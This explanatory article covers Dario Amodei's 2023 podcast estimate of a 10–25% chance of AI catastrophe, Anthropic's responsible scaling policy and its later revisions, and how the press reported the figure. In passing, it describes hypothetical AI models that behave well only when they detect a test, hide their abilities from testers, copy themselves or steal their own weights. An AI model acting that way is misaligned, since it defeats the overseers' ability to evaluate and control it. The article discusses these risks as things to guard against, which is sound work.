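# Dario Amodei on The Logan Bartlett Show (2023) and the 10–25% estimate of AI catastrophe

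## The October 2023 episode: OpenAI, scaling and the founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. On 6 October 2023 The Logan Bartlett Show released *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, an interview with him lasting an hour and 49 minutes. The host, Logan Bartlett, invests in software companies for the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures, and his podcast is mostly about building start-ups. Towards the end of the interview, Amodei estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Journalists and critics cited the figure, and Amodei still stood by it in June 2026.

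P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person gives to AI leading to disaster. There is no agreed definition of the disaster or the period it covers. For this reason, when the podcaster Liron Shapira asked Harlan Stewart for a number, Stewart first distinguished the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone from the chance of disaster if such a system appeared tomorrow.

The episode came out on October 6, 2023. OpenAI, Amodei's former employer, had released GPT-4 that March. At the end of May, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both signed the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September, Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and on September 25 Amazon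 announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company.

The episode's chapter list begins with Amodei's time at OpenAI (13 minutes) and the question "Are scaling and AI safety intertwined?" (six minutes). It then moves to Anthropic's early days, investors and business, followed by a short exchange on pausing AI progress, Amodei's main safety worries, bias, the responsible scaling policy and his testimony to Congress. The second half is looser and covers GPT-3 and GPT-4, "the memification of a CEO", Amodei's dislike of the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), predictions for 2024, and open-source models. The part that people remember, the chapter on the probability of catastrophe, lasts less than three minutes (1:38:03 to 1:40:52) and is followed by a chapter on misuse. Redpoint also released the conversation on its AI podcast, Unsupervised Learning, as *Anthropic CEO Dario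 Amodei on the Future of AGI, Leading Anthropic*. The full title there ends with "AI Doom Chances".

Amodei explained his reasoning on OpenAI, scaling and safety in several other interviews that summer and autumn, in the months before the episode. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) is the transcript of a July conversation with the journalist Jeremy Kahn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him at length in August in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. In *Improving AI*, Amodei and Midha (2023) discussed scaling laws for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on the day of the Amazon announcement.

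### Scaling laws

Amodei trained as a biophysicist and came to AI through speech recognition. At the Chinese company Baidu, in a group under Andrew Ng, his task was simply to build the best speech system he could, with plenty of data and processors. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and saw steady gains each time. Between 2014 and 2017, he told Patel, he found the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics, and he came to believe that it was general. By then he had moved to OpenAI, where he rose to vice-president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3.

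The pattern can be stated precisely for language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the model's loss is the average of this over a large body of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

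In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, Amodei among them, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that, as long as neither data nor training time holds a model back, its loss follows a power law:

L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and Nc is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13 that the researchers fitted to their measurements. The loss falls steadily as the model grows, but slowly, because the exponent is small. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, and a hundred times multiplies it by about 0.70. Halving the loss by size alone would require a model roughly nine thousand times larger.

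The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and about 1.60 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 10 percent to about 20 percent. These are the law's values under ideal conditions, not measurements of the two models, but they show how much improvement OpenAI could expect from a hundredfold increase in size. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data and computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the best balance of size and data, finding that developers had been making models too large for their training text.

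Amodei told Patel that a model's loss can sometimes be predicted to several significant figures, but that nobody could say in advance when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Abilities may develop more gradually than they appear to. In some cases, he said, the probability that a model gives to the right answer to a sum climbs from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets the sum right. He could not say why scaling works at all. His tentative picture was that language contains a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and that each increase in model size captures a bit more of the tail.

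### What Amodei expected

Bartlett spent almost twelve minutes on predictions for 2024 and later. In August Amodei had told Patel that he expected the scaling laws to continue, leaving aside any slowdown for safety or regulation. He said developers might run out of data or computing power, but he would not bet on either. If progress did stop, and no change of architecture helped, he would suspect the training objective. When a model is trained to predict every token, most of the training goes toward common ones, and the few tokens that determine whether a program works could get lost among them. Developers would then have to turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for reaching a goal. He thought this would slow them down a little, because somebody has to design the reward.

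Part of this can be checked against Amodei's 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. By then, reinforcement learning had become a normal part of scaling rather than a fallback. Amodei thought progress since 2023 had gone roughly as he expected, though he had not foreseen the specific direction code would take. This was his own assessment of his predictions, but the miss fits his 2023 account, in which he claimed to know the overall curve much better than the order in which abilities would arrive.

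He had also acknowledged earlier mistakes. In 2020, after GPT-3, he thought models had already learned most of what there was to learn about language, and that adding reinforcement learning might be a better use of effort than making them larger. Scaling alone then kept working for longer than he had expected.

### Whether safety work needs strong models

Amodei told Patel that a model trained only to predict text learns facts, but that this training doesn't determine what the model should value. Scaling therefore makes a model more capable without making it safe, and someone has to do the safety work separately. People who worry about AI agree on this. Amodei also claims that safety and capability are intertwined, because some safety methods can only be tested on strong models.

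His own teams' work at OpenAI is an example. In 2017 they were developing a way to train AI systems on human judgements, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips while people picked the better of two attempts. Backflips have little to do with human values, so Amodei wanted to try the method on language, but GPT-1 was too weak. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he needed a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation" about values and preferences. On this account, OpenAI built GPT-2 partly for safety research.

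Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic later developed for Claude, depends even more on the strength of the model. As Amodei explained it to Fortune, developers write down a set of principles and have the model answer a question. Another copy of the model then judges whether the answer follows the principles, and the developers use that criticism to train the model. A model that cannot follow the principles or recognise a bad answer cannot produce useful criticism, so the method would appear to fail on a small model even if it works on a large one.

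Not all safety research needs the largest models. Anthropic's early work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, used tiny models with one or two layers. Even when safety research does need large models, a company that builds them for that purpose also shows its competitors what such models can do and gives them a reason to hurry.

GPT-3 is the main case for this objection. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand processors to OpenAI, and that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on a single model. Some colleagues preferred to scale up in smaller steps. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but hold back the release, and use the lead to make the model safe. In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers. According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models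 because of GPT-3, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same.

How much this matters depends on whether somebody else would have built such models soon anyway. Amodei told Fortune that his group were "among the first believers" in scaling, and that the idea became widely accepted only later. If so, it is hard to argue that someone else was about to build a model like GPT-3, and the group probably made the race begin sooner. The case against founding Anthropic in 2021 is weaker because GPT-3 already existed and other companies had seen it, though a new competitor would still add some pressure.

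Amodei's reply is that a company can build a strong model without rushing to sell it. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he recalled that Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude to avoid setting off a race. The delay is some evidence that he is sincere, but it achieved little, because the race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

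### Leaving OpenAI

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with much of the group that had worked on scaling laws. *The making of Anthropic* lists seven co-founders: Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Four of them had co-written the scaling-laws paper. In a conversation Anthropic recorded with the founders, one of them says they began working together at the time of the release of GPT-2, which OpenAI put out in stages for fear of misuse, and describes it as a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing".

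Anthropic needed a great deal of money as a new company, and it raised about $500 million in 2022 from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people around it, months before FTX collapsed. According to Bartlett's chapter list, the episode's section on FTX lasts a minute and a half and its section on Amazon lasts fifteen seconds.

When Fortune asked in July 2023 why he had left OpenAI, Amodei described, without criticising anyone, a group there who believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power. The group also believed that computing power alone would not give a model good values. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," he said, and so they started a company.

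In June 2026, Amodei gave a different account in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. When Emily Chang asked him what had really happened, he said there had been disagreements about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", and noted that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it is hard to stay when you feel that you cannot trust someone and that their values are not what they say they are. He spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty".

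In 2023 Amodei talked about the trust that the people who left OpenAI had in one another, and in 2026 he talked about the trust they had lost in the company. He also went from describing safety as the reason for leaving to describing it as something colleagues can reasonably argue about.

The change came before the Bloomberg interview. The Decoder quotes Amodei on the danger of working for someone "whose motivations are not sincere", apparently from his July 2025 conversation with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Fortune (2025) also covered that conversation, in which Amodei did not name Altman. *Dario and Daniela Amodei*, a short profile in Fortune, gives a third explanation, that the siblings left because they worried OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would compromise safety. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that this explanation was false. It would also be awkward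 for Anthropic, which has itself raised $8 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

None of these accounts dates from the time of the departure, and Amodei had reasons to slant each of them. In July 2023 he ran a much smaller company and had little to gain from a public quarrel. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a few days, saying that he had not been consistently candid, and after that, accusing OpenAI's leadership of dishonesty carried much less risk. By 2026 the two companies were close rivals. A Wall Street Journal account, which To Vima republished, gives the later version some outside support. It draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and traces the tension between the founders back to 2016, to a group house in San Francisco where the Amodeis lived. Personal distrust therefore probably played a part by 2020, but the account does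 not show whether the disagreement about safety would have been enough to cause the departure without it.

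## The responsible scaling policy and the dangers Amodei described

The October 2023 episode of The Logan Bartlett Show spends about seven minutes on Amodei's biggest safety concerns, another seven on the responsible scaling policy, and two on whether AI progress should pause.

Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* that Amodei had divided the risks of AI into short, medium and long term that July, on stage with Kahn at a Fortune conference in Utah. The short-term risks were bias and misinformation, which models already caused. In the medium term, which Amodei put at "a couple years", models would get better at science, engineering and biology, and people could use them to do "very bad things" that they otherwise could not. The long-term risks would come from models that could act, through a robot or on the internet, as well as write text. Such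 models might become too autonomous and hard to stop, and at the extreme they could threaten humanity's existence. Amodei advised people not to "freak out" about this, since it was not going to happen tomorrow.

### Misuse and misalignment

The medium-term danger in this scheme is misuse, in which people, organisations or states use an AI system to do harm. The long-term danger is misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its developers did not intend, even if nobody intends harm. A model that reliably did whatever its user wanted would be hard to lose control of, but it would also be very useful to a terrorist.

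The two dangers need different remedies too. Against misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse, monitor for suspicious requests and protect the weights (the parameters of the trained model) from theft. These measures don't show what goals a model has, and a capable model with bad goals might behave well whenever it detects a test. Amodei (2026) still distinguishes the two dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on a developer's safeguards and tests, while the risk of losing control depends on careful training, on seeing what happens inside the model, and on a willingness to hold it back.

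### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic's (2023) responsible scaling policy took effect on September 19, seventeen days before the episode came out. It defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. This threshold is far lower than the civilisation-scale disaster in Amodei's estimate, so an event could easily be a catastrophe under the policy without counting towards his 10 to 25 percent.

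Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level pairs a degree of dangerous capability with two sets of safeguards, because a model can be dangerous both if someone steals it and if the company offers it to users.

| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for keeping it | Safeguards for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
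| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful (Claude 2) | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, filters |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself and surviving unaided | Security that should stop most criminals and make theft expensive for states | Attack by expert testers, automated monitoring, quick repair of weaknesses |
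| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined in 2023 | Left undefined | Left undefined |

Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive on its own or steal its own weights, so the safeguards for that level are mostly against misuse. It left the harder problem of misalignment largely to ASL-4. It warned that a model at that level might be aware enough to hide its abilities from testers.

Anthropic decides a model's level by testing it for the abilities of the next level up. For misuse, it compares what a person could do with the model to what they could do with search engines and textbooks. For autonomy, the model reaches ASL-3 if it succeeds at half of a set list of tasks. The tests count anything the model could do after further tuning that costs up to 1 percent as much as its training. A model's refusals therefore don't lower its level, because a thief could remove them with a little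 tuning.

The same reasoning applies to open-source models, which Bartlett and Amodei discussed for four minutes. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. Anthropic conceded that it might be "difficult or impossible" for an ASL-3 model with published weights to pass the expert attack test, which comes close to ruling out open release at that level.

### From a test result to a release

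The policy called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods, so a better algorithm counts as more compute. Anthropic also aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous.

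Suppose that Anthropic is training a model to use 20 times the effective compute of its predecessor, which was safely ASL-2. Anthropic finds nothing when it tests the model at 4 times, but at 16 times the model passes the biological weapons test, which triggers the alarm. The alarm point must lie between 4 and 16 times, and the danger begins at six times that point, between 24 and 96. Even if the danger begins at 24, the model has not reached it. But the calculation depends on the sixfold margin being right.

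If the ASL-3 security is ready, Anthropic activates it, defines the tests for ASL-4 and continues training. If it isn't, Anthropic stops training while staff assess how dangerous the model is. If they find that the test was too cautious, Anthropic writes a better one and amends the policy before resuming. If the model is close to being dangerous, training stays paused until the security is ready. If the model is already past the danger point, the company locks down the weights, and its security chief and chief executive meet to consider deleting them.

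Under the safeguards for use, leading experts test a finished model before its release. They spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model with all its protections switched on. If they succeed, Anthropic delays the release, but it can meanwhile offer the model to a few vetted users, such as cancer researchers who need its knowledge of biology.

In February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior safety staff told Amodei days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people make biological weapons. The testers, who were at a conference in Santa Cruz, offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way. After almost a week they concluded that the model was below ASL-3, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". The policy had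 a real but mild effect on the company, since the testers reached the conclusion it wanted.

### Two kinds of pause

Bartlett's question about a pause was topical because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had published an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading laboratory paused its training.

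Anthropic's policy also committed the company to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its safeguards could not keep up with its models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The pause would apply only to Anthropic, begin only after a worrying test result, and last until the safeguards were ready, whereas the letter called for every laboratory to stop immediately, whatever its models could do.

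A conditional pause doesn't interrupt work until there is a reason to, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the tests. The six-month pause needed no tests but required everyone to agree. Anthropic's promise didn't depend on anyone else, which looked like an advantage in 2023.

Amodei has since argued against a general halt. A reader commenting on *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a post about a later interview, paraphrased him as saying that pausing the technology was not possible. The reader contrasted this with a March 2023 Anthropic essay, which the reader said had accepted that a halt might be necessary. In November 2026, while calling for a slower pace, Amodei described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe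 AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### What became of the promise

Anthropic first rewrote the policy in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls it found in the first year on its page of policy updates. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and it had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. The new version dropped the margin, which nobody could yet measure with confidence, and allowed six months between tests instead of three. Early signs of self-copying now triggered more testing instead of ASL-3. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

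In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's commitments had held up "pretty well". Three weeks later the company dropped its commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said the main biological danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, not from the few employees capable of theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

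This was 22 months after Amodei gave Fortune his "couple years" estimate for dangerous misuse. But Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not shown that it had.

At that point Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to keep this commitment whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the former. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap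 of safety goals that it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of these goals early, an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trials ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

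Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has such a model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will wait until it can too. If a careless rival is close behind, it does not promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" doing so.

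The main objection is that limits a company can rewrite do not really constrain it. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, and no outside authority can block the changes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had himself bound before he heard the Sirens.

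The post, also published on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a defence written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity. The author grants that the policy was easy to read as binding, but points out that Anthropic could always revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The 2023 text only partly supports this. It allowed for revisions, but Anthropic foresaw loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Versions from October 2024 onwards included a wider exception for cases where rivals lacked safeguards. Anthropic had never promised to leave the policy unchanged, but it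 gave up the pause under competitive pressure that the first version required it to resist.

Anthropic credits the policy with pushing the company to build the filters that ASL-3 required. The company also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic can also still hold a model back, and on November 30, 2026 it did. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its protections against hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in general release so that safeguards can keep up. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits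 pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors apparently did not expect a six-week delay to do the company serious harm. A longer delay, with a competitor pulling ahead, would be a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to hold models back.

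## The 10–25% estimate and how it was reported in 2023

Most later reports repeated one sentence from the episode's chapter "Probability of AI Catastrophe". In it, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at "somewhere between 10 percent and 25 percent". The American news site The Blaze, in *Google invests $2 billion in AI company*, also quoted him on the remaining 75 to 90 percent chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". Amodei thought that if people could avoid the downsides, AI might cure cancer, lengthen human life and solve problems like mental illness.

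IBTimes UK quoted Amodei's description of where the danger comes from. He spoke of "something going wrong with the model itself", and of the risk that people, organisations or nation states misuse the model or that it induces conflict among them. The estimate therefore covers misalignment, misuse and conflict combined. Conflict is a separate item because AI could cause a war even if nobody misused a model and no model had bad goals. For example, a state might attack a rival that it feared was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI.

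Amodei had given a similar estimate in July 2023, when Kahn asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go "really well" but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong, Fortune (2023) reported. By October, the top of his range had risen to 25 percent. This is weak evidence that he had become more worried, since he was speaking off the cuff both times and described the bad outcome differently each time.

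### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

Amodei did not say in the quoted answer how much of the 10 to 25 percent was extinction. Extinction would clearly count as a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, but so, presumably, would an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild. He did take extinction seriously as a possibility. Control AI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations, has him saying in July 2017 that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. The chapter list of The Logan Bartlett Show has a separate entry, "Will AI destroy humanity?", which lasts 35 seconds and comes almost forty minutes before the estimate.

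The other half of Amodei's answer doesn't clarify the estimate much. The 75 to 90 percent chance that "everything goes fine" is exactly what remains after subtracting the risk from 100, so it has to cover every outcome short of a civilisational catastrophe. That would include an AI-assisted attack that killed five thousand people, which Amodei surely didn't mean to call fine. He was talking loosely, and the figures can't be read very precisely.

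A person's estimate of the risk from AI can more than double depending on how catastrophe is defined. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within the same period. Both estimates appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

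Christiano also specified a period, whereas the quoted part of Amodei's answer has none. As an illustration of what this does, suppose that the risk is the same every year. If the total risk over n years is P, the yearly risk is

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For a total of 25 percent over ten years, r is about 2.8 percent a year. Over a hundred years, r is 0.29 percent for the same total and about 0.11 percent for a total of 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range. His answer is thus compatible with yearly risks that differ by a factor of more than 25. Someone who meant 25 percent over a century, spread evenly, would expect less than a 3 percent chance of catastrophe by October 2033.

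The assumption of constant risk serves only to simplify the arithmetic. Amodei told Fortune that existential risks lie at the end of the "AI exponential", the rapid growth in what models can do. On that view, the danger is small at first and concentrated in the years when AI becomes very powerful, whenever that happens.

The phrase "this technology is developed" suggests that the estimate assumes such AI gets built. If so, the overall risk is lower than the quoted figure. For example, if there were an 80 percent chance that someone builds the technology this century, a 25 percent risk given that it exists would become 20 percent overall. Yoshua Bengio's estimate from the same summer, also about 20 percent, started from an even chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade. He would presumably have given a higher number if asked to assume such AI would exist, so the two men's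 similar figures may reflect quite different levels of worry.

Several risks that are each below 10 percent can combine to a total within Amodei's range of 10–25 percent. Suppose that misalignment, misuse and conflict each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86, so the total risk is about 14 percent. For a total of 10 percent, each risk would need to be about 3.5 percent, and for 25 percent, about 9 percent.

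If one in five of these catastrophes killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be about 3 percent. These inputs are invented, and Amodei might have thought that most of the catastrophes he had in mind would kill everyone. But a person can hold the 10 to 25 percent view and still think extinction unlikely. The dangers are also probably not independent. States in a conflict over AI would have less time to check that their models were safe, so misalignment and conflict would tend to occur together, and the total for the same three inputs would be somewhat below 14 percent.

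### From the podcast to the headlines

The first clearly dated coverage of the estimate appeared on October 17, eleven days after the Logan Bartlett episode. *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) is a podcast episode about doomsday scenarios from Newcomer, a newsletter that covers start-ups, and its guest is a science fiction writer. The title is far more alarming than anything Amodei is quoted as saying, but it describes the show's theme, not his estimate. The introduction accurately quotes both ends of his range. It also points out that even by Amodei's estimate, the most likely future is a more boring one in which AI doesn't try to destroy anybody.

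On October 25 the conservative site NewsBusters published *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), whose full headline gives AI a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans". The first lines of the article repeat the claim as a chance of "wiping out humanity". One in four is the top of Amodei's range, and a headline with "one in ten" would have been just as faithful to what he said. (He did use the single figure of 25 percent two years later, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).) The article also turns a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation into the death of everyone. This is the more serious error, because readers can recover the range from the quotation further down the article, but cannot tell from it that Amodei's category was wider than extinction. The headline is also wrong to call him an ex-ChatGPT researcher, since he left OpenAI almost two years before it released ChatGPT.

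IBTimes UK ran its story in the week before the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The story opened by saying that the chance of AI "destroying the world" "could be as high as 25 per ...". Readers can at least see from "as high as" that 25 is a maximum. But the article puts "destroying the world" in quotation marks, and the phrase doesn't appear in any of the passages it quotes from the interview.

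The Blaze reported the figure in a story about Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic, $500 million of it at once and the rest over time. The headline said that Anthropic's chief executive "admits" a one in four chance of destroying humanity. "Admits" makes the estimate sound like something Amodei had tried to hide, but he had volunteered a similar one on a conference stage in July. The story was out by October 31, when the technology blog ArnoldIT made fun of it in *Google Gets into a One in Four Chance to Destroy Humanity* (2023). Under a picture, the blog joked that there was "only a 25 percent chance" of AI destroying humanity, also leaving out the lower figure.

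These reports were probably based on an earlier article, possibly the Daily Mail report that The Blaze credits, rather than on the recording. NewsBusters, IBTimes UK and The Blaze all quote Amodei's remark about cancer and mental illness and cut it in the same place. IBTimes UK dated the interview to "last week" and The Blaze to "earlier this week", though the episode was by then more than two weeks old. So the "one in four" version may well come from a single journalist's choice, and the number of outlets that used it is not evidence that listeners understood Amodei that way.

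On December 6 Kevin Roose wrote about p(doom) in The New York Times, under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". Roose reported that Amodei "puts his between 10 and 25 percent", which restored the lower bound. But the sentence left out Amodei's own description of the outcome, so readers had to decide for themselves what "doom" meant. Axios later defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while the If Anyone Builds It page also counts similarly disastrous outcomes. The Times reported the number more accurately than the October headlines had, but it told readers less about the event than Newcomer's introduction did.

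### Control AI's criticism

The estimate was also useful to campaigners. Control AI, a group that started in October 2023 in the run-up to the Bletchley summit, wanted to stop governments from endorsing responsible scaling policies. It complained to IBTimes UK that firms which thought their products might kill everyone were the ones "calling the shots when it comes to regulation". The article carries no reply from Anthropic. It quotes a similar warning from Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, that powerful technology companies were trying to "capture" the summit. Leahy had a connection to Control AI, as its Andrea Miotti also worked at Conjecture.

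Miotti and Wasil (2023) set out the argument at length that October in *Taking control*. They cite Amodei's figure correctly, as the chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe", though in a passage about extinction. Their main complaint is that scaling policies put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a company may carry on until a test shows that a model is dangerous, whereas companies in other dangerous industries have to show that a product is safe before going ahead. They add that each company decides for itself how much risk is worth taking, that nobody enforces its commitments, and that nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things to test for. They propose a single international laboratory for the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below 10^24 computing operations per training run, which they describe as roughly the size of ChatGPT.

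Some of this criticism was unfair to Anthropic's 2023 policy. Miotti and Wasil wrote that such policies need not specify whether a company will pause after finding a dangerous ability, but Anthropic's did require a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. They were right that Anthropic had no plan yet for ASL-4. Their warning that a company could drop its commitments by pointing to a careless competitor overstated the exception in the 2023 policy, but it was a good forecast of the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

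The point about who shapes regulation doesn't depend much on the exact number. If Amodei believed there was even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, his company was helping to impose a large risk on people who had no say in it, while standing to profit if things went well. That is a good reason for governments not to leave the rules to the companies, but a weaker reason to ignore what the companies propose, since a developer who admits to a large risk may be better placed to advise on it than one who denies it.

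Control AI was less careful with the figure in its own publicity. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes all the major AI laboratories as "themselves admitting that AGI has a 10-25% chance of wiping out humanity". This attributes Amodei's estimate to the whole industry and again changes catastrophe to extinction. The group had the correct wording, since its page of quotations includes the original sentence with its date.

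### How AI researchers answered a similar question

Amodei's range was not unusual in his field. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Those who answered about extinction each saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Mean | Median |
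|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes this | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

People usually compare Amodei's estimate with the version that has a time limit. Its mean of 14.4 percent is inside his range, while its median of 5 percent is half his lower figure. The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very large answers. The upper quartile was 19.9 percentage points above the lower one, so at least a quarter of the group answered about 20 percent or more. Amodei was therefore more worried than the typical researcher, though many gave similar or higher estimates.

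The comparison could mislead in either direction because the two estimates cover different outcomes and possibly different periods. The survey's outcome had to be permanent, or as bad as extinction, so a terrible war from which humanity recovered would count toward Amodei's estimate but not the researchers'. He might have given a lower number if asked the survey's question. But the survey covered a fixed century, and if Amodei had a shorter period in mind, his view was more alarming than it appears from the comparison.

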